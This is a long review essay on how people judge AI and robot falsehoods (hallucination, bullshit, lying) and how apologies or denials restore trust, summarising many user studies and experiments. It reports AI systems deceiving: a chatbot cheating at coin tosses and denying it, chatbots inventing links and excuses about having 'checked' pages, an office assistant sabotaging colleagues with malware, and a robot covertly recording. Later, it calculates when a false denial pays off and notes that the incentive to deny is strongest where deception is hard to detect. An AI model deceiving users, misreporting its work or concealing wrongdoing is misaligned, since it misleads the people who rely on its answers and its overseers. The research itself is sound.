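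Bullshit doesn't clearly fit either of Banks's two categories. Banks treated "making up" as a sign of intention, although people can make something up without caring whether anyone believes it. One interviewee explained that AI systems predict which text fits best "rather than verifying facts". Banks used this remark to illustrate hallucination, but it is also close to what Frankfurt called indifference to truth.

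The interviewees more often described trickery when the chatbot had something to gain. In another conversation, it proposed a coin toss, and the user would have to donate to an AI welfare charity if they lost. The chatbot won three times in a row and denied cheating. Twenty people called this bad behaviour, and 13 described it in terms such as manipulation, trickery or cheating. The invented flying dog benefited nobody. It was also absurd, and people might react differently to an invented journal article that was plausible enough to fool someone.

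Real users have given similar accounts of more ordinary falsehoods. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025), Zhan, Xu and colleagues use "banal deception" to mean false beliefs that arise from how a technology presents information, without the machine intending them. They interviewed 12 ChatGPT users in January and February 2024. Nine said that ChatGPT doesn't deceive people intentionally because it has no consciousness. One saw a competence violation rather than an integrity violation: "It hasn't lied to me. I take it as incompetence."

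Only six of the 12 offered an explanation for the false answers. Three of them thought ChatGPT tries to answer any question with something that sounds right, whether or not it is accurate. This description is very close to bullshit, but two of the three were also among the nine who denied that ChatGPT intended to deceive.

### Whom people hold responsible

Participants in the apology study also doubted that chatbots have minds. On a seven-point scale, they rated chatbots 2.39 on average for humanlike qualities such as intentions, beliefs and consciousness. This is well below the midpoint, though Ashktorab and colleagues call it moderate. Chatbots averaged 2.53 for control over their own actions and responsibility for the consequences.

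Chatbots scored higher on agency, at 3.77. That scale included understanding how others feel and telling right from wrong. It also included remembering things and making plans, which people can attribute to a program without thinking it is conscious.

When participants explained their ratings of control and responsibility, 39% said that chatbots are just programs, and 31% said that humans create and control them. Another 30% described them as machines without consciousness or emotions. These answers were about chatbots in general, and the researchers didn't ask who deserved blame for the invented reference. The study therefore can't show whether people who see more of a mind in a chatbot blame it more for making things up.

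Zhan and colleagues asked 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States who was responsible for misleading answers. Half chose ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. In 12 interviews, where people could name more than one party, eight named the developers, five the company running the service and four the users. Only one person held ChatGPT solely responsible.

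That person's reason was that they dealt directly with ChatGPT, and they hadn't considered who else might be involved. Some of the 21% in the survey may have reasoned the same way, or meant only that ChatGPT caused the problem.

As in the hotel experiment, the result could also depend on which answers the researchers offer. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), an experiment with mock jurors, compares how people divide fault when they can and can't assign some of it to the AI. Surveying chatbot users this way would show whether those who blame ChatGPT would otherwise blame its makers or the person who believed it. The mock-juror study also separates moral blame from financial responsibility, since someone might blame the chatbot but expect the company to pay.

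Many of Banks's interviewees blamed the user in the conversation for asking a vague question or for continuing to argue with a machine. Others blamed the programmers. Users who have just discovered a false reference may be less inclined to blame themselves.

### What people do after a false answer

After receiving deceptive answers from ChatGPT, about 54% of users in the survey by Zhan and colleagues kept using it as before, 39% used it less and 7% decided to stop. But the researchers recruited only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, which excluded anyone who had quit over such answers before then.

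The survey also covered much more than fabrication. The most common complaints were oversimplified answers (54%) and outdated information (47%), while only 16% of participants reported fabricated stories. The results are therefore better evidence of how people tolerate poor answers in general than of how they react to fabricated ones.

The interviews suggest why it is a problem when a chatbot mixes truth with invention. One marketing manager asked ChatGPT for a list of leading thinkers in the industry and got some real names and some that belonged to no such person. Eight of the 12 interviewees cut back on using ChatGPT for the kind of task where it had misled them. Four said their trust had fallen, but others had come to trust it more as they learned what it did well.

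*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, meaning invented or incorrect answers that sound plausible. Of the 187 who used language models, 49% said that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one.

The researchers conclude that people adjust their trust to the situation instead of becoming generally mistrustful. One participant trusted the answers completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when the answers had to be correct. A quarter of users described checking an answer according to what might happen if it was wrong.

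This is a fair description of many participants, but it understates how much trust others lost. Half reported losing at least some trust, and only 11% explicitly described adapting their trust to the situation. Unchanged trust also has several possible explanations, since some users had been sceptical from the start, and about a third had never noticed a hallucination or weren't sure whether they had.

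A few people lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. One wrote that they now felt insecure about "every answer AI has ever given me." These people learned about a general weakness from one case, as a reader of Alice's story might.

Noticing a chatbot's mistakes affects how people act as well as how much they say they trust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that always argued for the wrong answer. The assistant persuaded them 21% of the time when they learned the right answer after each conversation, and 48% when they didn't.

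People may also overestimate how carefully they check. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% said they always verified answers and 11% said they never did. When Yazan and colleagues recorded people's browsing, nearly a third of participants never opened a non-AI page. This comparison is rough because the tasks and participants were different. Some of the people surveyed also said they verified everything, then admitted that they relied on summaries without checking them.

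### When users confront the chatbot

When a user asks a chatbot about a false answer it gave, the reply can change how the user sees the mistake. Erdal's (2025) master's thesis, *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, analyses 24 real conversations in which users followed up on a chatbot's errors over several messages.

In one conversation, the chatbot gave the wrong number for an asteroid, and the user asked, "did you hallucinate?" The chatbot denied it, and the user replied that hallucination in AI was a well-known phenomenon. For this user, the word meant a technical fault. They kept asking for an explanation before returning to their questions about the asteroid.

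In another conversation, the chatbot supplied several download links that didn't work. The user eventually asked whether these were fake websites it had made. The chatbot said yes and apologised for misleading the user, who answered, "Dick move dude". The user had asked the chatbot to play a character, so the confession may not be typical. But the exchange still shows how repeated failures can come to look like deception partway through a conversation.

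Erdal argues that the chatbot's reply repeats the explanation suggested by the user's question. A language model with no memory of why it produced an earlier answer can't report why it did so. The confession is therefore poor evidence that the links were a deliberate trick, and the denial in the asteroid conversation is equally poor evidence about what caused that error.

A chatbot can also make up explanations for its mistakes. After giving a third dead link to a laptop support page, one chatbot suggested that the address might have changed since it "last checked", although it had never checked. A user who believes this will blame the website and may trust the chatbot more than they should, while one who doesn't has caught it in two falsehoods. In the Hawaii conversation, one of Banks's interviewees thought the chatbot's answer sounded like gaslighting when the user questioned its suggestions.

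### Whether the word matters

Writers who object to the word "hallucination" often worry that it will affect how people think about chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Mills and Angell to say "AI mirage" instead. A hallucination seems to happen inside the machine, while a mirage is a misleading appearance that the user sees.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in Scientific American that calling ChatGPT a bullshit machine helps counter the ELIZA effect, the tendency to attribute human qualities to a computer program, named after a 1960s chatbot. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) summarises a reply by Gunkel and Coghlan, who point out that "bullshit" also describes the program in human terms. They don't object to metaphors but think "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are more apt.

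An experiment could test part of this disagreement. If Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right, people who read that a chatbot bullshitted should credit it with less of a mind than people who read that it hallucinated, and should blame its makers more. But "bullshit" might have the opposite effect, because it sounds like an accusation.

A short search found no experiment that changed only the word used for a chatbot's falsehood and measured blame. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports a related finding by Petersen and Almor that describing an AI system as an agent rather than an instrument affects how people divide responsibility for harm between the system and its creators.

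How a chatbot is presented can also affect whether people think it has a mind. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video presenting language models as companions thought the models had more developed cognitive and emotional capacities than other participants did. Videos presenting them as machines or tools changed attitudes but not beliefs about mental capacities. A word that suggests a mind might therefore lead people to blame a chatbot more, but a neutral word such as "error" might do little to reduce blame.

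The researchers' wording could have influenced the results described above. Ashktorab and colleagues asked about a "mistake", Banks about good or bad behaviour, and Ryser and colleagues about hallucinations. Zhan and colleagues recruited people who said they had received "deceptive" responses, a category that included outdated information. Someone who wouldn't call outdated information deceptive might not have qualified for that survey.

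### The missing comparison

The same search found no experiment that presented one AI falsehood to different people as a lie, as a statement made with no regard for truth, and as an honest error. The student who asks a coffee company's chatbot for a study on blood pressure could serve as the story. Every participant would read the same false reply, naming a study that doesn't exist, and learn one of three things about how it came about:

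1. The chatbot had information that no such study existed and named one to mislead the student.
2. The chatbot produced a plausible reference without checking whether the study existed.
3. The chatbot searched a normally reliable database, which listed the study by mistake.

The company should stand to gain from the reply in all three versions. Otherwise only the lie would have an obvious motive, and the researchers couldn't tell whether people were reacting to the motive or to the chatbot's disregard for what its information showed. The student should also discover the falsehood the same way each time, and the chatbot should offer the same correction.

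Participants could then say whether the chatbot lied, how much they blame the chatbot, the company and the student, and whether they would trust the chatbot's next answer. Researchers could also give them a new reference and let them choose whether to check it. For some participants, the story could include the word "hallucination", "bullshit" or "error", to separate the effect of the label from the effect of the cause.

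The experiment would need more than 600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in severity of only 0.26 points between two of the three versions. That was the difference between the invented reference and the wrong booking time.

Even if people condemn a chatbot less for making things up than for lying, they might not trust its next answer more. A chatbot that lies to sell coffee may still be reliable about train times, but one that never checks whether its references exist could be wrong about anything.

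## How people judge deliberate deception and harmful choices by machines

People judge a machine's deception very differently depending on its purpose. A chatbot may lie to sell coffee, but machines can also deceive people to spare them pain, to hide what the machine is doing or to seem more human. People also distinguish between a machine that harms someone by mistake and one that knowingly takes the risk.

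### A kind lie, a hidden camera and a sore robot

The philosopher John Danaher classifies robot deception by what the robot misrepresents. It can mislead people about the outside world, conceal an ability or state that it has, or fake one that it lacks. Rosero and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, wrote a story for each kind and recruited 498 people online, each of whom read one of the three:

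- External state deception: a robot looks after Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease. She asks when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago but tells her he will be home soon.
- Hidden state deception: Alex rents a holiday home with a robot housekeeper that seems able only to clean. Without Alex's knowledge, it records video while it works.
- Superficial state deception: a robot in a home goods shop helps a colleague, Anita, carry a couch. It says, "I'll be feeling really sore tomorrow", although it has no feelings. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to help her.

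Only Maria's robot clearly lies. The housekeeper conceals something without saying anything. The robot in the shop is closer to Frankfurt's bullshitter. In Rosero and colleagues' story, it talks about whatever will help it bond with the other workers, so its remark depends on that effect rather than on how it feels.

| | Lie to Maria | Hidden recording | Claim of soreness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval, from −100 to 100 | 23 | −75 | −39 |
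| Average deceptiveness, from 0 to 100 | 62 | 78 | 60 |
| Called the behaviour deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
| Offered one of the common justifications | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Said nothing could justify it | 6% | 36% | 23% |
| Thought someone else was also deceptive | 21% | 80% | 25% |

People found the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the claim of soreness, but approval of the lie was 62 points higher. How deceptive an act seems is therefore a poor predictor of whether people will condemn it. People who defended the lie mostly said that it prevented harm or spared Maria's feelings. Nearly everyone who defended the claim of soreness said that it helped the robot bond with its colleagues. But the false claim also left another worker to carry the couch, which may be why so few people defended it.

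For each of the three stories, 20–23% of people were unsure, so ordinary people did not find the robot in the shop harder to classify than the other cases. The researchers had expected more people to be unsure about it, because scholars disagree about whether a machine that fakes feelings deceives anyone.

Each kind of deception appeared in only one story, so we can't separate the effect of the kind of deception from that of its purpose. The lie was meant to help Maria, while the recording probably served the owner of the house. A robot could instead lie for profit, or conceal an ability for a kind reason, such as listening for falls without telling an anxious patient. The recording also invaded Alex's privacy, and people might have objected to that even if the robot had announced it. Only 60–72% of people in each group clearly named the intended behaviour when the researchers asked what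 they had been judging.

Readers of these stories were not deceived themselves, but participants in experiments on human-robot interaction have been. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2024), in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed 16 experiments in which a robot deceived the participants. One robot cheated at rock-paper-scissors, another blamed a human partner for its own mistake, and a third made a happy gesture even after participants answered wrongly. The effects ranged from lower trust to greater engagement and better performance. The reviewers didn't pool the results because the experiments measured such different things. One experiment supplied 1,565 of the 2,663 participants, while the smallest had 14. The review therefore gives little support to any general rule that deception by a robot makes people trust it less.

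### Whom people suspect behind the robot

Four in five people who read about the hidden recording thought that someone besides the robot had been deceptive. Of the 161 readers, 111 named the owner or manager of the house and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. These answers don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that people saw this deception as coming more from the designers than from the robot. People named programmers or developers more often after the lie to Maria (36 of 169).

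This is probably because the holiday home has an owner who could gain from the recording, while nobody in Maria's story gains from the lie except perhaps Maria. People may look for whoever had a motive, and a developer is one candidate among several. People were asked who else had been deceptive, and they did not divide blame between that person and the robot, so their answers don't show whether they thought the owner was more at fault than the robot.

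People who know that someone programmed a robot don't always accuse that person of deception. When asked about justification, some participants said that the robot was just following its programming. Among them, 43% of those who read about Maria and 62% of those who read about the shop still said that nobody else had been deceptive.

Rosero and colleagues see a risk in this, citing an argument by Jonathan Gratch and Nathanael Fast that people can avoid blame by acting through an artificial agent. In one experiment they describe, students studying for an exam received harsh feedback, and they blamed the source less when they thought it was a program than when they thought a person was responding through an avatar.

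Other experiments suggest that people shift responsibility to those in charge. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) found that when an organisation delegates work to AI, people tend to place more of the responsibility at the top of its chain of command. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) cites studies in which people blamed service robots for mistakes less than they blamed the firms using them. These findings are compatible with Gratch and Fast's argument if people hold an organisation responsible when they think of it, but often don't think of it while dealing with the machine.

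Esposito and colleagues argue that robots can't really deceive and are only instruments of deception, so the people who develop them bear all the responsibility. Most readers of the rental story would probably find this view too narrow, because they suspected someone who may have had no part in designing the robot.

### A missed explosive and a faster route

A machine can also harm someone by pursuing a goal that the person doesn't share. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared this with harm by mistake. They had 44 students, nearly all Dutch, search for enemy troops in a military computer game, led by a partner who could detect explosives. Half of the students had a human soldier as their partner, and the other half had a four-legged robot. An experimenter in the next room controlled both, though the students with the robot thought it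 was acting on its own.

Each student completed two missions with the same kind of partner. A mission went as follows:

1. The partner gave an instruction and then reported that they had avoided an explosive. The student rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity.
2. The partner gave another instruction, and soon afterwards an explosive went off a few metres ahead. It did no harm. The student rated the partner again.
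3. The partner explained what had happened and later gave a third instruction. The student rated the partner once more before learning whether this last instruction was sound.

In one mission, the partner admitted giving bad advice and explained, "My sensor was too weak to detect the explosive." In the other, the partner said it had recommended the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times, it acknowledged that it had put the student in danger. Half the students heard the error explanation first, and half heard the choice explanation first. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

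| Explanation | Ground of trust | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The error explanation raised all three ratings. Benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels, but ability regained less than half of what it had lost. After the choice explanation, ability again recovered partly, integrity did not change detectably, and benevolence fell further. Students also liked the partner less after the choice explanation, though they were not significantly less willing to take it on another mission.

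Kox and colleagues expected the choice explanation to help perceived ability more than the error explanation, since a partner who takes a calculated risk hasn't failed at anything, but it did no better. Some students seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

The explanations may not have caused the recovery in ability ratings. Every group received one, so the ratings might have risen simply because time passed without another explosion. This can't account for the difference in benevolence and integrity ratings, because the same amount of time passed in both missions. But the wording could have contributed to that difference, since the partner said "I failed" only in the error explanation, which made it sound more like an apology.

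### Why a risky choice is not a lie

A partner that chooses the faster route hasn't lied, because it says nothing it believes to be false, and it explains its reasons openly afterwards. It doesn't intend to harm the student either, since the mission was to search the area quickly as well as thoroughly. At most, it let the student assume that safety came first. Kox and colleagues suggest that not disclosing its priorities could have seemed dishonest, which might be why its perceived integrity did not recover. Having the partner state its priorities before the mission could test this.

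The experiment is still relevant to lying because it shows that people care whether a machine caused harm because of its limited abilities or because of its priorities. A lie also comes from the speaker's aims, and it should damage trust in the speaker's integrity more than an honest gamble does, because it breaks a rule most people accept. Kox and colleagues didn't test this, so we can't estimate the size of the damage from their ratings.

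An explanation may also work differently after a lie, because someone who has caught a machine lying has good reason to doubt its account of why it lied. The students had little reason to doubt what their partner told them about the explosion.

Users might see an invented reference as an error if they think the chatbot couldn't search for a real one, or as a choice if they think it skipped the search to answer faster.

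### Judging people by intentions and machines by outcomes

The students responded to the partner's reasons whether it was a human or a robot. In contrast, Hidalgo and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. They showed dozens of stories to 5,904 people in the United States, who were randomly assigned to read that either a human or a machine had done the same thing.

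The conclusion comes from a statistical model of how wrong people thought an action was. In simplified form:

wrongness = a × harm + b × intention + c × harm × intention

The last term lets the effect of harm depend on intention. If c is large, people condemn a harmful act much more when it seems deliberate. If b and c are close to zero, only harm matters. In the study, judgments of machines depended mostly on harm, while judgments of humans depended more on the combination of harm and intention.

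To illustrate with made-up weights, suppose that wrongness is 0.6 × harm for a machine and harm × intention for a human, with both harm and intention between 0 and 1. An act with a harm of 0.8 scores 0.48 for a machine, whether or not it was deliberate. For a human, it scores 0.08 if it was almost entirely accidental (an intention of 0.1) and 0.72 if it was clearly deliberate (0.9). People would then judge the machine more harshly than the human after an accident, but less harshly after a deliberate act.

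The stories broadly fit this pattern. People judged self-driving cars more harshly than human drivers for hitting someone who had jumped in front of the car, and for crashing because of a falling tree. They were also harder on machines that took a risk in an emergency and were unlucky. But they were harder on humans who discriminated in hiring or school admissions, and gave humans more credit for correcting such discrimination.

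Part of the reason is that people tended to see human actions as either very deliberate or hardly deliberate at all, and machine actions as somewhere in between. They could therefore see a human driver's crash as an accident that was nobody's fault, but the same crash by a self-driving car as more like an error.

People judge humans largely by outcomes too, so the slogan about intentions and outcomes exaggerates the difference. Harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in wrongness ratings for both humans and machines. Adding intention and its interaction with harm raised this to 43% for machines and 48% for humans. The model also treats harm and intention as fixed features of a story, although people's ratings of both depended on whether they were reading about a human or a machine. Hidalgo and colleagues call this a "heroic assumption" and warn that the pattern doesn't hold in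 every case.

The model suggests that people would condemn a human more than a machine for the same harmful lie, because lying is deliberate. Kneer found that people blamed the robot receptionist about as much as the human one for lying, but the lie harmed nobody, and the model predicts little difference when there is little harm. A lie that led a guest to miss an important appointment would be a better test.

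### Lack of skill and bad motives

Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a report for the US Air Force, describes a way of changing the reason for a loss without changing its size. Participants lent money to a partner, either a human or a robot, who collected boxes in a virtual maze and then paid them back. The game lasted five rounds, and the money was real. In the third and fourth rounds, participants got back only half of what they had lent, for one of these reasons:

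- Lack of ability: the partner ran into buildings, wandered off to places without boxes and so lost money.
- Lack of integrity: the partner collected as many boxes as before but broke its promise and kept most of the money.
- Lack of benevolence: the partner mostly collected red boxes, which earned money that it couldn't share.

Across several versions of the experiment, with 953 people online and 204 in person, robots lost more trust than humans did, but this depended on the reason. Failures of ability had a much stronger effect than failures of benevolence or integrity. Kox and colleagues describe a later paper by Alarcon's group in which people judged robots more harshly than humans for lack of ability, but judged humans more harshly for lack of integrity or benevolence.

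These results partly support Hidalgo and colleagues, since people again made more allowance for incompetence in humans and for bad motives in machines. But the reason for the loss affected how much people's trust in a robot fell, even though participants lost the same share of their money in each case. This suggests that people didn't judge robots by the outcome alone.

One possible explanation is that people expect different things from machines than from other people. Alarcon reviews research showing that many people expect machines to perform almost perfectly, so a clumsy robot may disappoint them more than a clumsy person. They may not expect a robot to be generous, so they may mind less when it isn't.

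### What could reconcile these results

Kox and colleagues may simply have missed a real difference between human and robot partners. With 22 students in each group, they were likely to detect a difference in overall trust only if it was large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. Their human partner was also just a character on a screen who gave instructions and couldn't hear replies. Students rated it 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot. So the experiment is weak evidence that people judge humans and robots alike.

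The robot's reasons strongly affected how students judged it, and the small sample doesn't explain why. Students with a robot partner gave it a final benevolence rating of 3.8 when the explosion was explained as an error and 2.7 when the same explosion was explained as a choice. Intention therefore matters to at least some judgments of machines, although Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, which explains Hidalgo and colleagues' model, describes it as irrelevant.

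One difference is that Hidalgo and colleagues' model is about how wrong an action was, while Kox and colleagues measured trust. Trust depends on what people expect to happen next, so it also depends on why the harm happened. A weak sensor may miss the next explosive, but a partner that puts speed first may lead the student into danger even with a perfect sensor.

The studies also differed in how participants learned about intentions. Hidalgo and colleagues asked people how intentional an action seemed, and people may be unsure how to answer this about a machine. That would explain why they placed machines in the middle of the scale. In the military game, the robot told participants its reason in the first person. People might judge machines mainly by outcomes when they know little about the machine's intentions, and pay more attention to intentions once the machine explains them. Repeating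 Hidalgo and colleagues' scenarios with some of the machines explaining their intentions would test this.

A machine's manner may have a similar effect. *When Expressive Humanoid Robots Are Awkward, People Become Wary, Study Says*, an article in the trade magazine *IMPO*, describes research in which people became more suspicious and less trusting when expressive robots made conversational mistakes than when emotionless ones did. People treated the expressive robots' mistakes as violations of social rules rather than malfunctions. Brain scans showed activity in an area associated with working out what others intend. In an account of what appears to be the same research, George Mason University says that participants met the robot face to face and that the team expects the findings to matter for AI assistants. If so, a chatty assistant that makes things up could attract more suspicion than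 a plain search tool that returns the same false reference.

No single experiment has tested these explanations together. Such an experiment would need to vary whether the partner is human, what reason it gives and how much harm it does, then ask people how wrong the action was and how much they would trust the partner next time. It should also let people ignore the partner's advice. The students in the military game had to stay close to their partner whatever they thought of it, so their ratings don't show whether they would have followed it by choice.

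### From one AI to all of them

People who catch one machine misbehaving may also think less of other machines. Manoli and colleagues tested this in two preregistered experiments, using a story about an office assistant. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. This disrupted its colleagues' work and got many of them into trouble. In the neutral version, it downloaded ordinary software and did its job.

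In the first experiment, 720 people read about either a chatbot or a human personal assistant, then rated either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general. In the second, 684 people read about an AI or human assistant called Ezal, then rated both AIs and humans in general. The table shows how likely people thought each group was to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7, after reading about one of its members.

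| Group | After the neutral act | After the immoral act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

One chatbot's sabotage made people think worse of all chatbot assistants, and a human assistant's sabotage made them think worse of human assistants. The two effects were not statistically different. In the second experiment, the AI's act lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but the human's act had no detectable effect on their opinion of humans. People also became less inclined to think that AIs deserve moral concern, with the average falling from 4.28 to 3.65.

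Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and say that people judged AIs more harshly. Opinions of AIs did fall further than opinions of humans, but they had started higher. Even after reading about the AI's sabotage, people still thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general.

The larger change could also be reasonable, because people with little experience of AI should learn more from a single case. Suppose someone has dealt with four AI systems, one of which behaved badly, and with a thousand people, 400 of whom did. One more case of bad behaviour raises the share from 25% to 40% for AI systems, but only from 40% to 40.06% for people. Different chatbots may also run on the same language model and share its faults, whereas one office worker's dishonesty is little evidence of a stranger's.

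Manoli and colleagues suggest instead that people see AIs as more alike than they are, as people often do with groups they don't belong to. Both explanations could be right, but they lead to different predictions about someone who learns that two chatbots come from unrelated companies and use different models. If people are reasoning carefully, this should reduce the effect of one chatbot's behaviour on their opinion of the other, but it should make little difference if they simply see all AIs as one group.

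This kind of spillover may not require bad intentions. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 earlier experiments by Chiara Longoni and colleagues, with more than 3,000 people, about mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human's mistake lowered their opinion of other humans.

It is unclear whether a chatbot's lie would damage the reputation of other chatbots more than a mistake would. Manoli and colleagues compared sabotage only with ordinary work, and the assistant's false excuse was a small part of the harm it caused. They also asked about morality, not about whether people would believe another chatbot's answers. A more direct test would have people read about a chatbot that lied, made something up or made an honest mistake, then see whether they check an answer from a different company's chatbot.

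## What restores trust after an error, a fabrication or a deception

Trust repair is anything someone says or does to restore trust after a breach. A person accused of wrongdoing can apologise, deny it, explain it or promise to do better, and developers can make a machine give the same replies. Research on people suggests that the best reply depends on whether the breach seems to come from a lack of skill or a lack of honesty.

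### Apology and denial between people

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked 200 students to act as managers hiring a tax accountant. The students watched a job interview in which the recruiter mentioned an unproven accusation from the applicant's last workplace that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard her accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough (a competence violation), and others heard her accused of doing it on purpose (an integrity violation). The applicant either took responsibility, apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

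In a pilot study, 71 other students rated the applicant before the accusation and again just after it, before she replied. The table combines the two sets of results. All ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | Rating | Before | After the accusation | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Integrity | 5.32 | 3.51 | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Lack of knowledge | Likelihood of hiring her | 5.28 | 3.26 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
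| Deliberate | Integrity | 5.11 | 2.14 | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Deliberate | Likelihood of hiring her | 4.84 | 2.00 | 3.57 | 4.45 |

An apology generally worked better than a denial when the accusation was about knowledge, and a denial worked better when it was about dishonesty. Neither reply fully restored the students' willingness to hire the accused candidate.

Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single act. Skilled people sometimes fail, so one failure is weak evidence of inability, while one home run shows that a player can hit them. When people judge honesty, a bad act is stronger evidence than a good one, because they expect an honest person to stay honest whatever the temptation but know that a dishonest one may behave well when watched. One theft is therefore enough for people to see someone as a thief, and years of good behaviour may not change their minds.

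A falsified tax return can be much stronger evidence of dishonesty than a mistaken one is of incompetence, as a hypothetical example shows. If a bad accountant gets one return in five wrong and a good one gets one in twenty wrong, a mistake multiplies the odds that the accountant is bad by four. If a dishonest accountant falsifies one return in ten and an honest one falsifies one in ten thousand, a falsified return multiplies the odds that the accountant is dishonest by a thousand.

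An apology confirms guilt but also signals an intention to improve. After a failure of skill, confirming guilt does little further damage to trust, and people find the intention believable. Admitting to a dishonest act does much more damage, and people doubt the promise to reform. A denial at least leaves them unsure whether the act happened.

The apology may have helped mainly because admitting fault looked honest, rather than because people expected the applicant to learn. If they had expected her to learn, the apology should have raised their opinion of her competence, but students who heard that she lacked knowledge rated it at 4.56 after an apology and 4.46 after a denial. The apology instead improved their view of her integrity.

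### When the truth comes out

Anyone who denies a real deception deceives people again, so the apparent advice to deny integrity violations is honest only for the innocent. In a second experiment with 444 students, Kim and colleagues tested what happens when people learn the truth. After the interview, the students read a ruling by the state accountancy board that the applicant was either guilty or innocent.

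| Accusation | Ruling | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Lack of knowledge | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Deliberate | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

Overall, a guilty applicant did better if she had apologised. But when she had falsified the return on purpose, people rated her integrity about as low after an honest apology as after a denial that the board had shown to be false. Kim and colleagues call it irrational to penalise the second lie, the denial, so little. Their own theory could also explain the small penalty, since a second lie adds little to what people already think of someone they know to be dishonest.

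Students thought the guilty applicant who apologised and the one who denied guilt equally lacking in integrity, but they were still much more willing to hire the one who apologised. Restoring reliance is therefore different from restoring belief in someone's honesty, and after a proven deception an apology seems to have been able to restore only reliance.

Together, the two experiments give a rough estimate of when a guilty applicant gains from a false denial. While the accusation of deliberate fraud was unproven, applicants who denied it were rated 0.88 points higher for hiring than those who apologised. Once the board had confirmed the fraud, those who had denied it were rated 1.25 points lower. If the chance of exposure is p, a guilty applicant who cares only about being hired gains from denial when 0.88 × (1 − p) is greater than 1.25 × p, or when p is below about 41%.

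When a chatbot denies inventing a reference, the chance of being caught is far above that threshold, because the user can search for the title. But a user may never find out that a chatbot concealed something in its records, so the incentive to deny is strongest for deceptions that are hardest to detect.

In the last row of the second table, an innocent applicant who had apologised for deliberate fraud scored 3.39 for integrity after the board cleared her, compared with 5.30 if she had denied it. Ashktorab and colleagues note that chatbots tend to accept responsibility for anything a user is unhappy with and rarely push back. If people judge machines as they judged the applicant, a chatbot that apologises for a lie it didn't tell could lose trust and not regain it when the user learns that its answer was right.

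### A robot that breaks its promise

Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, in *I Don’t Believe You*, tested apology and denial with a machine. Their 82 participants each played ten one-minute rounds of a shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. Players occasionally received a power-up, which they could use either to score extra points or to freeze their opponent for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to freeze the participant. It then did so:

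1. As it broke the promise, Echo exclaimed either that it had hit the wrong button (competence) or "Yes! You're immobilized!" (integrity).
2. After the round, Echo either apologised or denied having pressed the button.
3. In the next round, the participant received a power-up and could freeze Echo in return.

Among participants who heard that Echo had hit the wrong button, 14% froze it at this first opportunity if it apologised and 29% if it denied responsibility. Among those who heard it celebrate, 30% froze it after an apology and 60% after a denial. Freezing the opponent earned about 58 points on average, compared with 90 for the other use of the power-up, so participants who retaliated usually gave up points. Many who froze Echo said they wanted to get back at it.

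In the questionnaire at the end of the game, participants trusted Echo more when it had apologised for the supposed slip than when it had denied it (3.54 against 2.73 out of 7). When Echo had celebrated, they trusted it slightly more after a denial than after an apology, but the difference was not statistically significant. These ratings followed the pattern Kim and colleagues had found, but clearly supported only the part about competence. They also differed from the participants' behaviour, in which denying a deliberate act was the worst reply.

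Sebo and colleagues suggest that people retaliated in the heat of the moment and answered the questionnaire after calmer reflection. The later rounds fit this, since participants who had heard Echo celebrate were no longer significantly more likely to freeze it at their second and third opportunities. By then, participants also had some evidence that Echo wouldn't freeze them again, because it had received another power-up in the eighth round and taken the points.

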